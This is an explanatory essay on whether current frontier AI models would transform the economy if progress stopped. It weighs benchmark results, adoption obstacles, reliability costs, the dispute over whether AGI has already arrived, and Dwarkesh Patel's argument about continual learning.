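# Would today's AI models transform the economy if they were fully put to work?

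## The claim and what would make it true

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given date. Today's write software, draft legal documents, analyse spreadsheets and prove theorems, and many firms pay to use them. Economists, AI researchers and business writers disagree about how much these models could change the economy if no better ones ever arrived. A thought experiment, the frozen-progress question, isolates this disagreement. If every laboratory stopped releasing improved models tomorrow, and firms went on adopting the existing ones for as long as they needed, how much would the economy change?

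Some writers think today's models would change the economy a great deal, because the models are good enough and firms have barely begun to reorganise around them. The management scholar Ethan Mollick has imagined a halt in AI progress, and gentic.news' *The AI Plateau*, a summary of his argument, concludes that AI's economic effect now depends on how well organisations implement it. Others think the models lack abilities that ordinary jobs require and that no amount of adoption can supply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, argues from usage data at OpenAI and Google that AI does real work far less well than its standard test scores suggest. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, by the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), counts the gap between AI's performance on clean tasks and messy ones among the four biggest unresolved questions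 in forecasting AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI of human breadth).

Both answers depend on what it means to put a model to work. In an accounts department that pays suppliers, a bare model can read an invoice that a clerk pastes into a chat window and work out what the firm owes. Engineers can add a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The model can then open the invoice folder, look up the matching order and move on to the next invoice unprompted. A model that uses software tools to work through many steps by itself is called an agent. Integration takes longer, because the firm has to connect the agent to its ledger, decide what the agent may pay without a signature, settle who answers for mistakes, and change the clerks' work.

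"Today's models" also needs a date. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days of each other in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new model took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported on 26 November that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Results on everyday work were much less striking. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.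 In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

### Three sizes of transformation

Writers use "transform" for changes of very different sizes. The smallest is a gain like the internet's, with new industries and noticeably faster productivity growth for a decade or so, while most people keep jobs their predecessors would recognise. A bigger change would be to automate much office work within years. AI agents would do most of what clerks, analysts and administrators do now, and accounts departments would have few or no staff.

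Change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution is larger still, and AI that causes it is called transformative AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, trace the term to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, who meant AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. They add that forecasters often define this measurably, as either a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. These measures are very different, since an economy could automate a good part of its desk work and still grow at roughly its old rate.

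Living standards in advanced economies have risen about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution, according to Anton Korinek's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Korinek and a co-author compared a "business as usual" scenario, in which AI automates tasks gradually as in past decades, with scenarios in which transformative AI arrives. Output grew steadily and wages rose under business as usual, while output grew more than tenfold and wages collapsed in the transformative AI scenarios.

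The same evidence can support the claim that today's models would produce an internet-sized gain and count against the claim that they would cause an industrial revolution. As a hypothetical example, suppose careful trials established that today's models, fully integrated, halve the time needed for a fifth of all working hours. The economy would save a tenth of its hours, and output per hour would rise by about 11%. Spread over ten years, that is roughly one extra percentage point of growth a year, which economists would regard as a very good decade. Now suppose the same fifth of the work became instantaneous and free. Output per hour would rise by only 25%, because the other four-fifths of the work would take as long as before. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues more generally that AI has to transform all the essential sectors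 of the economy and all the steps of innovation, and that if it transforms only some of them it starts to resemble past inventions.

This arithmetic leaves out new products and faster invention, which people who expect explosive growth emphasize most. But they usually have in mind AI more capable than today's models. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk from the time of GPT-4, the advocate of explosive growth means AI that can do most or all human tasks, including running companies and designing scientific experiments, and grants that such systems would be far beyond any that then existed. Models have improved enormously since then, but Hong's result suggests that in November 2026 they had not reached that level.

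The invented trials are weak evidence about office automation. A firm whose clerk works twice as fast with AI still needs a clerk. Automation depends on whether a person still has to be involved, which a measured speed-up doesn't show. The economic stakes look large. In a RAND growth model, annual growth between 2025 and 2045 is 3.8 percentage points higher in a world that embraces autonomous agents than in one that keeps AI as an assistive tool. But the agents in that model include systems well beyond present ones, and the scenario assumes that developers have solved the safety problems.

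Forecasts can also seem to conflict because they date different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists tend to forecast when its effects will be measurable. So a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap comes from how the survey worded its questions, but part presumably reflects a belief that deployment is slow.

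### Four kinds of obstacle

If a capable model exists and the accounts department still employs its clerks, some obstacle has kept the model from replacing them. The possible obstacles fall into four kinds, and the outcome of each of the ten cases below depended on which kind was present.

Cost and access come first because they are the easiest to see. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, from a company that benchmarks models, reports that Fable 5.2 at its highest setting took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 for each task in the company's test index. Those are hard tasks, but nobody would pay anything like that to process an invoice. Costs change quickly, though. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task.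 Access sometimes depends on the seller's policy. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, only to organisations it has vetted. Even if models stopped improving, prices would probably still fall, since chips and the software that runs models could go on improving.

The adoption camp thinks the obstacles are organisation, data and permission. For example, the order records sit in a system that the agent cannot reach, the auditor wants a human signature, and no manager will take the blame for a wrong payment. A general-purpose technology is one, like electricity, that spreads widely and prompts further inventions. According to the consultancy McKinsey, such technologies have also needed complementary innovations, infrastructure, rules, capital, and people willing to change how they work, and the gap between a new capability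 and its full benefit has historically taken decades to close. These obstacles go away with time, even without a new model. A telltale sign of them is that two firms use the same model on the same work and get very different results.

In the opposite case, the model lacks a needed ability and fails however often the firm runs it and however well the engineers connect it. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations of the kind its own researchers write. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful. Critics often say models also lack continual learning, the lasting improvement that employees get from experience on the job. If they are right, a frozen world would never gain that ability.

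The remaining obstacle, unreliability and the cost of checking, is harder to place, because the model can do the work and sometimes does not.

### Why both sides claim unreliability

According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in a benchmark on real spreadsheets and reports on all five independent attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt must therefore be between 62.5% and about 91%. Even at 91%, an accountant who relied on it would have to check every figure, because nothing marks the wrong ones in advance.

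The software engineer Infante has worked through what this does to a business. He describes the models as having a high ceiling and a low floor, meaning they can sometimes do tasks that are beyond most people but sometimes fail at tasks a child would get right. His example is a firm that translates non-fiction books. A human translator who charges $60 an hour needs 300 hours to translate a book of 5,000 sentences, which comes to $18,000. Reviewing a machine translation takes 100 hours, or $6,000, plus the time to redo whatever is wrong. Each wrong sentence that reaches print costs the firm $50 in lost future business, a figure he admits is arbitrary.

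Below about 35% accuracy, the machine slows the work, because correcting its output takes longer than translating from scratch. At 50%, the machine and a reviewer together save around a fifth of the cost, and the saving grows steadily as accuracy rises. The firm still employs translators as long as it needs the review. If it published unchecked output with 5% of sentences wrong, it would lose $12,500 of business per book. At an error rate of 2.4%, the loss falls to $6,000, the same as the cost of the review, and below roughly that rate the firm does best to drop the reviewer. Its demand for translators, which had declined gently or even risen as cheaper books attracted more buyers, then falls to zero.

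Someone who blames slow adoption can read this as good news. Large savings arrive long before perfection, and the firm can lower the cost of checking with automatic tests, a second model that reviews the first, or a narrower assignment. The relevant error rate is that of the whole process, which integration changes. A sceptic would point out that the firm can do without the workers only at the far end of the curve, where each further step in reliability costs more than the one before. Infante compares this to self-driving cars. Waymo's vehicles could complete demonstration routes in 2010, but it took about a decade and a half to remove the safety driver. His forecast of substantial economic effects within five years also assumes that the models keep improving, whereas the question here is about today's models.

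Another reason for scepticism is that developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward that works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks whose correctness is hard to verify. Firms have to pay people to check those tasks. Models may therefore be weakest at the work that is most expensive to supervise, in which case better harnesses would help least with the work that most needs them.

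For any one job, an experiment could show whether the obstacle is adoption or the model itself. A firm would keep the same model and improve everything around it. If errors fell far enough for the firm to stop checking the model's work, the obstacle was adoption. If they fell that far only with a new model, the old one lacked a necessary ability. Whether today's models would produce a gain the size of the internet's or go as far as automating office work depends largely on which result is more common across the economy.

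### Why nobody can observe a frozen world

Such experiments are rare because models change faster than organisations do. A firm that began a year-long integration in early 2026 finished with different models from those it had planned around. It also can't simply keep the old model. TecAdmin lists a retirement date of no earlier than 9 November 2027 for Fable 5.2, so a company that needs two years to reorganise may lose its model before it finishes. Assessments go out of date too. Wiblin recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and changed his mind within two months.

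The pace of improvement may be rising. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a METR study using internal data from Anthropic estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's later November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure.

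This makes both fast and slow adoption hard to interpret. Use of AI may grow because people are taking up abilities that models already had, or because models have gained new ones. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that purchases made by AI agents rose 80-fold in three months, from a base too small to affect the economy, and he credits agents that had just become good enough for ordinary consumers. If models had been frozen before then, the rise might not have happened. Slow adoption may come from waiting for better models. NBER's summary of Korinek's work suggests that economists might do well to postpone some research projects until better tools exist, and a firm could reason the same way about an expensive reorganisation. The delay would look like an organisational obstacle, but a true freeze would end it because the firm would no longer expect progress.

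Researchers therefore work with substitutes: the history of earlier technologies, economic models, and trials that hold one thing fixed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot of such a trial. All participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a script for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or the later Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times that came from the model alone. If AI models had been frozen in February, none of that speed-up would have been available on this task. The pilot covered a single task with an easily measured outcome, the kind on which models tend to do best, and it could not show how much more a firm would have got out of Opus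 4.6 after ten years of learning to use it.

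## The essays that say AGI is already here, and their critics

Some writers say AGI has already arrived, but they mean quite different things by the term. A freeze in AI progress might do little economic harm if firms already had machines with a human range of abilities and only needed to put them to work. Not every definition of AGI implies that they do.

The first well-known statement of this view was *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Peter Norvig, a Stanford computer scientist. It compares that year's chatbots with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but unlike earlier machines, it could be programmed for many purposes. Earlier AI systems also did one thing each. Deep Blue played chess, and MYCIN, a Stanford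 program from the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments. Language models handle almost any topic, many kinds of task and dozens of languages. They can also pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, so engineers no longer have to collect and label data for each one.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models invented court cases and made arithmetic mistakes. They thought of general intelligence as a scorecard with many dimensions, so a system could be general and still score badly on some of them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), which compared their essay to older premature announcements, such as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision would take a summer to solve. *Position: Levels of AGI*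 (2023) defines AGI more strictly, as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks rather than one that can merely attempt them.

### The case in Nature

The most careful version of the claim appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four academics who work on philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science, answered yes. They started from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and made it more precise by defining general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth covers mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means performing strongly in those areas. Nobody can say exactly how much is sufficient, so they rely on clear cases.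 According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, these are a human being, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which lacks it despite being superhuman at arithmetic.

They also removed several requirements that no individual person meets. Erika Johnson's account for their university lists perfection, mastery of every field and abilities beyond the human range, along with a mind built like a human one. Chen complains that people confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. A law professor who can't do calculus is still generally intelligent, so a model shouldn't fail the test for having gaps.

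Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. A system in the lowest tier can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. In a March 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues judged that frontier models had reached the first two tiers, and did not think the third was necessary for AGI, since hardly any humans reach it. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis reported in November 2026 may belong in the third tier, although a mathematician also worked on it.

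The step from this evidence to the conclusion is what philosophers call an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for everything observed. People judge a stranger's intelligence this way, from what she says and does. If she solves an unfamiliar physics problem, gives sensible advice about a leaking roof and explains why a joke is funny, the best explanation is that she is intelligent, because luck and memorised answers are unlikely to account for all of it. No single test settles the matter, but the evidence adds up. Chen and colleagues argue that machines should be judged the same way, and they point out that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for the models.

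They then answer ten objections, according to Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026). Critics often call language models "stochastic parrots" because, in their view, the models recombine patterns from their training text without understanding. Chen and his co-authors reply that the models have solved new, unpublished mathematical problems, which had no answer to repeat. Others object that the models have no internal picture of the world. The reply is that a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances, and language models can answer questions of that kind.

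Four further replies matter most for the question of work:

- To the objection that models have no bodies, they answer that people would think an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations took nothing from his intelligence.
- They accept that the models don't set their own goals or act unprompted, but say that intelligence doesn't require this. The Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers, would be intelligent even though it spoke only when someone asked it a question.
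- On hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, they note that people also have false memories and assert them confidently.
- Models need vastly more examples than a child does to learn a concept. But a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

### Disputes over the definition

The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting under the Daily Nous report, thinks the definition of AGI shifts during the argument. It starts from the tasks that humans can do, some of which involve moving a body. When critics point this out, the authors accuse them of applying a human standard, even though the original definition set that standard. Story says the disembodied alien may well be intelligent, but it would not have AGI as the authors first defined it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post, similarly finds a slip from talk of general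 intelligence to the loaded term AGI, though its main objection is to the question itself.

Will Conner criticizes the Oracle reply in the same discussion. He finds it plausible that any generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. If so, a system that only answers questions lacks something essential, and imagining one that people would call intelligent doesn't show that it is generally intelligent. The reply does seem too quick, because an oracle that knew everything may impress people by how much it knew rather than by its general intelligence.

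Marcus returned to the subject in 2026 with *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, in which he, Quattrociocchi and Capraro accuse the Nature article of redefining AGI. They appeal to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that definition, a system has to act and keep succeeding when conditions change. They also dislike economic definitions, which equate AGI with the ability to do a large share of economically useful work.

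People have used "AGI" in several ways for years, so we can't tell from its history which definition is right. But it matters that listeners may assume the older, stronger meaning. A firm that reads about AGI in Nature might expect a system that pursues its goals through changing conditions, when the essay claims only breadth and depth and explicitly sets goals aside.

### Tests and the abilities behind them

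The evidence for the expert tier consists mostly of exams and contests. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that a benchmark isolates a narrow skill and removes the context in which people use it, so a high score may reflect pattern recognition. Developers have strong financial reasons to train on material resembling the tests, and the models can then do worse on cases that differ only slightly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical studies in which models kept answering correctly even when the question left out information a doctor would need to answer it. The models' answers also became unstable when the researchers made small changes to the cases.

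According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, ability at one skill often predicts ability at similar skills in humans, but not in AI systems. When a job candidate has passed the bar exam, an employer learns something about her ability to interview a client, whereas a model's pass mainly shows that it can pass the exam. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the same point in 2023, when they acknowledged that frontier models were not fully qualified lawyers or doctors despite passing the exams.

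One study that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe compared how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people lowered their confidence or declined to judge, citing missing corroboration or the consequences of a mistake. The models tended to give confident ratings in the same cases, even when told that the evidence was uncertain. A measure of average agreement would miss this difference, which would matter in an accounts department, where a clerk needs to hold a suspicious invoice rather than pay it.

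Other parts of their argument have held up less well. They wrote that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, and that the mathematical results of early 2026 mostly came from searching and recombining known techniques, sometimes on problems that were unsolved only because they were obscure. But the Riemann Hypothesis is one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and its reported proof makes it hard to maintain that the models can only imitate mathematical competence. The critics' case is stronger for everyday work, as Hong's trial at Epoch AI suggests.

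### Whether the mechanism matters

Several critics would reject the conclusion even if the models passed every test. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing under the Daily Nous report, uses an old thought experiment to argue that behaviour alone can't define intelligence. A machine could pass any written test by looking up its replies in an enormous table that lists a good reply to every possible typed conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent.

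Maudlin also argues that an inference to the best explanation has to use all the available evidence. A shopper can tell at a glance that the pears in a grocery store grew on a tree, but a glance would not be enough if she knew that many people had been making imitation fruit. When a person answers well, the listener knows that a human brain produced the answer, which rightly counts as evidence that the person understands. When a computer answers equally well, the listener knows that engineers built it to produce such answers. Maudlin regards treating the two differently as ordinary reasoning from evidence, not prejudice. He would more readily credit a silicon alien with understanding, because it would presumably have evolved.

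Vannacci (2026) puts a similar objection more sharply in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature. Chen and his co-authors compare humans and language models as if both were black boxes, to be judged only by their outputs. Vannacci thinks only humans are black boxes, because nobody has an alternative explanation of how people think. Engineers designed the models and know that they work by statistically optimising the prediction of the next piece of text. If that mechanism fully explains the behaviour, he argues, intelligence adds nothing to the explanation. He doesn't rule out artificial general intelligence, but he would want evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism can't account for.

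The argument's weak point is its claim that the mechanism is known. Engineers know the training procedure and can inspect every number in the finished model, but this doesn't tell them how the model solves a problem it has never seen. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, says in Johnson's account that nobody understands why the systems succeeded or how their abilities emerged. Evolution explains the origin of human brains in equally general terms, and few people think this makes human understanding superfluous. Agüera y Arcas goes further and denies that prediction and intelligence are competing explanations. In an interview with the Poggio Lab at MIT, he says that intelligence is a form of prediction, whatever material carries it out, and that language models are therefore really intelligent.

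The media researcher Eryk Salvaggio objects that the tests are circular. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the Nature argument to functionalism, the theory that whatever consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. Developers optimise language models to produce text that looks thoughtful, so he considers such text poor evidence of thought. This objection is strong against the Turing test but weaker against a working program. Salvaggio accepts this, because code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell apart from one that can.

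The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues that the whole exchange confuses what it would be for a machine to have intelligence with how anyone could find out that it had it. He accuses the Nature essay of begging questions. The charge could apply to the olympiad medals, which are excellent evidence if intelligence just is a broad range of competent behaviour. Anyone who thinks intelligence is something further, which normally causes such behaviour, will want a reason to believe that the usual cause is at work in a machine, and more medals won't persuade them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already answered this kind of objection in 2023. They argued that a critic who demands that a system be built in a certain way is making a rule about the word "intelligence", and that if a test lets through systems that seem unintelligent, someone should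 write a better test.

An economist can leave most of this unresolved. If Maudlin's table held the right action for every invoice, the firm could let the clerk go, whether or not the table had a mind. But how a system works still matters indirectly, because a firm can test it on only a small sample of the situations it will meet. Employers have long experience of how people who do well on such a sample behave elsewhere. Nobody has a comparable basis for predicting how a model will behave, so the firm has to pay for more testing or checking.

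### A practical version, and a score that depends on the harness

In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026) bases his case that AGI has arrived on the word "general" rather than on a theory of intelligence. He points out that earlier landmark systems each did the one thing they were trained for, while language models surprised their builders by doing many things. He dates the arrival of AGI to 2020, when OpenAI researchers showed that GPT-3 outperformed specialised models on a wide range of language tasks. His rule of thumb is that anybody who has begun sorting kinds of generality is already looking at AGI. He admits that the models can't do physical work or many tasks on a screen.

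Some programmers came to the same view from experience in February 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 came out on the same day. The models could reason about new problems, plan, and pursue goals, and people who wrote code with them found they could delegate more to them than to a junior engineer. The venture capital firm Sequoia published an essay titled *2026: This is AGI*. In September, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there".

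Sloan mentions one kind of problem the models still struggled with, the new puzzles that the researcher François Chollet designs, which people solve in minutes. The latest set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. Humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a frontier model was 0.50%, from Opus 4.6, the model that had persuaded some programmers a month earlier.

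GPT-6 Astra did far better, but how much better depends on the software around it, called the harness. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026) reported two scores from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing context. Managing context means deciding which parts of a game's record to keep, shorten or discard, because the record of a long game may exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare models, and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

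Both scores are correct, but they are useful for different questions. To learn whether Astra is a better model than its rivals, one should hold the harness fixed, as otherwise the comparison partly measures the software engineers. If model progress stopped, however, engineers could keep building harnesses, so the higher score is a better guide to what Astra could eventually do on this test. The 37-point gap came entirely from software that a firm could install without waiting for a new model, which gives the adoption camp a clear example of an ability the model already had but poor integration had hidden.

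But a gain like that shouldn't be expected everywhere. A player can easily check whether they have won a game, and better harnesses help most on tasks that are easy to check. Each game in the test also starts afresh, so there is no history to know. An agent that handles the rules of an unfamiliar game perfectly may still not know, when working at a company, that one supplier always sends its invoices twice.

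### From intelligence to automation

The Nature authors argue that today's models have general intelligence, but they don't claim that the models could therefore take over a large part of the economy's work. Johnson reports that they blame economic demands for distorting the debate. Industry leaders ask for perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody asks of an individual before calling her intelligent. In the Nature authors' view, speed, efficiency and profitability may result from general intelligence but don't define it.

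The other essays are equally cautious about how much work the models can do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected AGI to generate great value in the years ahead. They discussed a test proposed by the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into a million dollars online. They thought models that could do this reliably were probably imminent, but doubted that making money was a good measure of intelligence. Sloan suspects that people in the industry hesitate to announce AGI because it feels as though more should have changed. He compares the models with personal computers, which spread to nearly everyone, as their early champions had hoped, but did not bring utopia. He also dates AGI to GPT-3, a 2020 model that could not have run an accounts department, however well it was managed.

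Sequoia comes closest to claiming that only integration is missing. *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) describes the firm's April 2026 conference, where its partner Pat Grady advised founders to exploit the "diffusion gap" between what the models can do and what Fortune 500 companies have deployed. His colleague Sonya Huang said that models, tools and harnesses had finally come together. Sequoia argues that start-ups can profit by closing this gap, but it doesn't estimate how much work would disappear if they succeeded. It also has a financial interest in the argument, since it earns its money from such start-ups.

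Marcus and his co-authors argue that claims of general intelligence are difficult to reconcile with the evidence on AI's economic value. They cite research suggesting that AI can reliably do only a small share of the tasks in a typical occupation, an estimate that it would raise total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a report that few firms earn meaningful returns from it. But this research dates from 2023 to 2025, so it concerns older models, and firms that had barely begun to reorganise would report low returns however intelligent the models were. Weak returns would count against general intelligence only if capable machines quickly produced profits, which is also in dispute.

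The example of a new employee shows why the inference fails. A graduate who joins the accounts department has general intelligence by anyone's definition, but her manager doesn't let her send payments on the first day. She learns how the firm does things, asks when she is unsure, remembers the answers, and notices when an expected invoice has not arrived. After some months she works without supervision. The firm needs these habits as much as her intelligence, and general intelligence is valuable to an employer largely because humans who have it go on to acquire such habits.

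The *Nature* essay answers the objections by arguing that a mind could lack initiative or a body, or make mistakes, and still be intelligent. That may well be right, but a firm would still have to make up for what the model lacks. The software around a model can mostly solve the Oracle problem, that the model never acts unprompted, by prompting it every morning on a timer. Bodies hardly matter in an office. Errors are harder to deal with. People make them too, as the essay says, but one commenter under the Daily Nous report points out that a human professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge runs out, while an AI's mistakes are much harder to anticipate. If so, a manager can choose which parts of a graduate's work to check but has to check nearly all of the model's.

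The chess comparison has the same limitation. Someone who needs a chess player today doesn't care how long the player trained, but an employer cares whether a worker will keep learning after being hired. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's case against automating office work with today's models centres on whether they can do that.

How much the claim matters to an economist therefore depends on the definition of AGI. There is a good case that AGI is here on Sloan's definition or that of Chen and colleagues, but this implies almost nothing about jobs. If AGI instead means AI that can do most economically useful work, its arrival implies almost directly that large-scale automation is possible. But olympiad medals can't establish that this kind of AGI has arrived. That would take evidence of models doing the work, and even the best scored little more than half on AutomationBench. Much of the public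 argument uses evidence that meets the first kind of definition to support economic conclusions that follow only from the second.

Automation also doesn't need general intelligence. Calculators took over arithmetic that clerks had done by hand, and the Nature essay's example of a machine without general intelligence is a calculator. Generality makes it easier to automate each additional task. Under the older methods that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe, a firm that wanted to automate a hundred small clerical tasks would have needed about a hundred collections of labelled examples. With a general model it can write a hundred sets of instructions instead, so many tasks that were too small to justify an engineering project become worth attempting. This is a reason to expect wide use of today's models even if they never improve, and it makes an internet-sized gain more likely. It leaves open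 whether people can stop checking the results.

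## Patel's reply to the claim that today's models could automate office work

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, Anthropic researchers Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas said they expected AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years, even if AI progress stalled completely and the models turned out to be uneven and to lack general intelligence. They reasoned that the work is very valuable and that data on each kind of task is fairly easy to collect.

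Bricken and Douglas's stall is looser than a strict freeze, because a laboratory could still record how accountants reconcile ledgers and train a model on the recordings using existing methods. They could therefore be right even if a strict freeze would leave most office work to people.

Patel disagreed in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025). He thinks large companies have failed to rebuild their work around language models because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because managers are stodgy. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast to tidy automatic transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, even though these are short, self-contained language tasks that should suit a language model perfectly. Claude 4 Opus could rewrite the transcripts, but he still paid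 a person to do it because the person learned what he liked.

### Learning on the job

Patel regards the lack of continual learning as the main obstacle. A language model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, hold its general knowledge and normally stay fixed once the company releases the model. Its context window holds the text of the current session, including the user's corrections. When the session ends, the context disappears, and the next session starts from the same weights.

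When Patel wrote essays with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it the results. By about the fifth paragraph it was making good suggestions, but by the next session this improvement was gone. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, extends its sessions by periodically summarising the history. Patel found that it would then undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

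Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at her first mistake and writing detailed notes for the next one on what went wrong. The next pupil, who has never played, reads the notes, attempts Charlie Parker and fails too, so the teacher improves the notes and tries another pupil. No child would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

The comparison is persuasive partly because saxophone playing is so hard to describe in words. Some of what an accounts clerk knows is easy to write down. A note that a certain supplier sends its invoices twice may be as useful as a year of dealing with that supplier. But a clerk also learns things she would never think to record, such as which late payments will annoy the finance director, and a model that depends on notes would miss them.

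Patel guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, and that more data would change little without continual learning. He gave no calculation. His estimate covers both the loss of one office job in five, which would be an enormous change, and the loss of one in fifty, which might hardly be noticeable. The estimate contradicts Bricken and Douglas, but it is compatible with a productivity gain as large as the internet's.

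### How much better tools could do

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz replied point by point and called a good deal of the problem a "Skill Issue". If four paragraphs of Patel's prose are enough to make the model useful, he argued, Patel could save a collection of such paragraphs and load them at the start of every session. Patel could protect the optimisation with a code comment explaining why it is there, as human programmers do. A firm can also train a small set of extra weights on its own examples, a technique called LoRA. In answer to the saxophone analogy, Mowshowitz said that a user can send in the same pupil, in the same mental state, as often as he likes, give her far longer notes than a child could read, and let her build her own tools. He was confident that with enough work he could program a robot to play the saxophone.

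He also pointed out how much employers invest in people. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and then an unprofitable residency, and in many other jobs a new employee costs her employer more than she brings in for years. Hardly anyone puts that much effort into an AI system, but if models stopped improving, employers would have no reason to wait for a better one. Patel's hundred hours are evidence of how hard a user will try while models are still improving, and a large firm with models that weren't going to change would try much harder.

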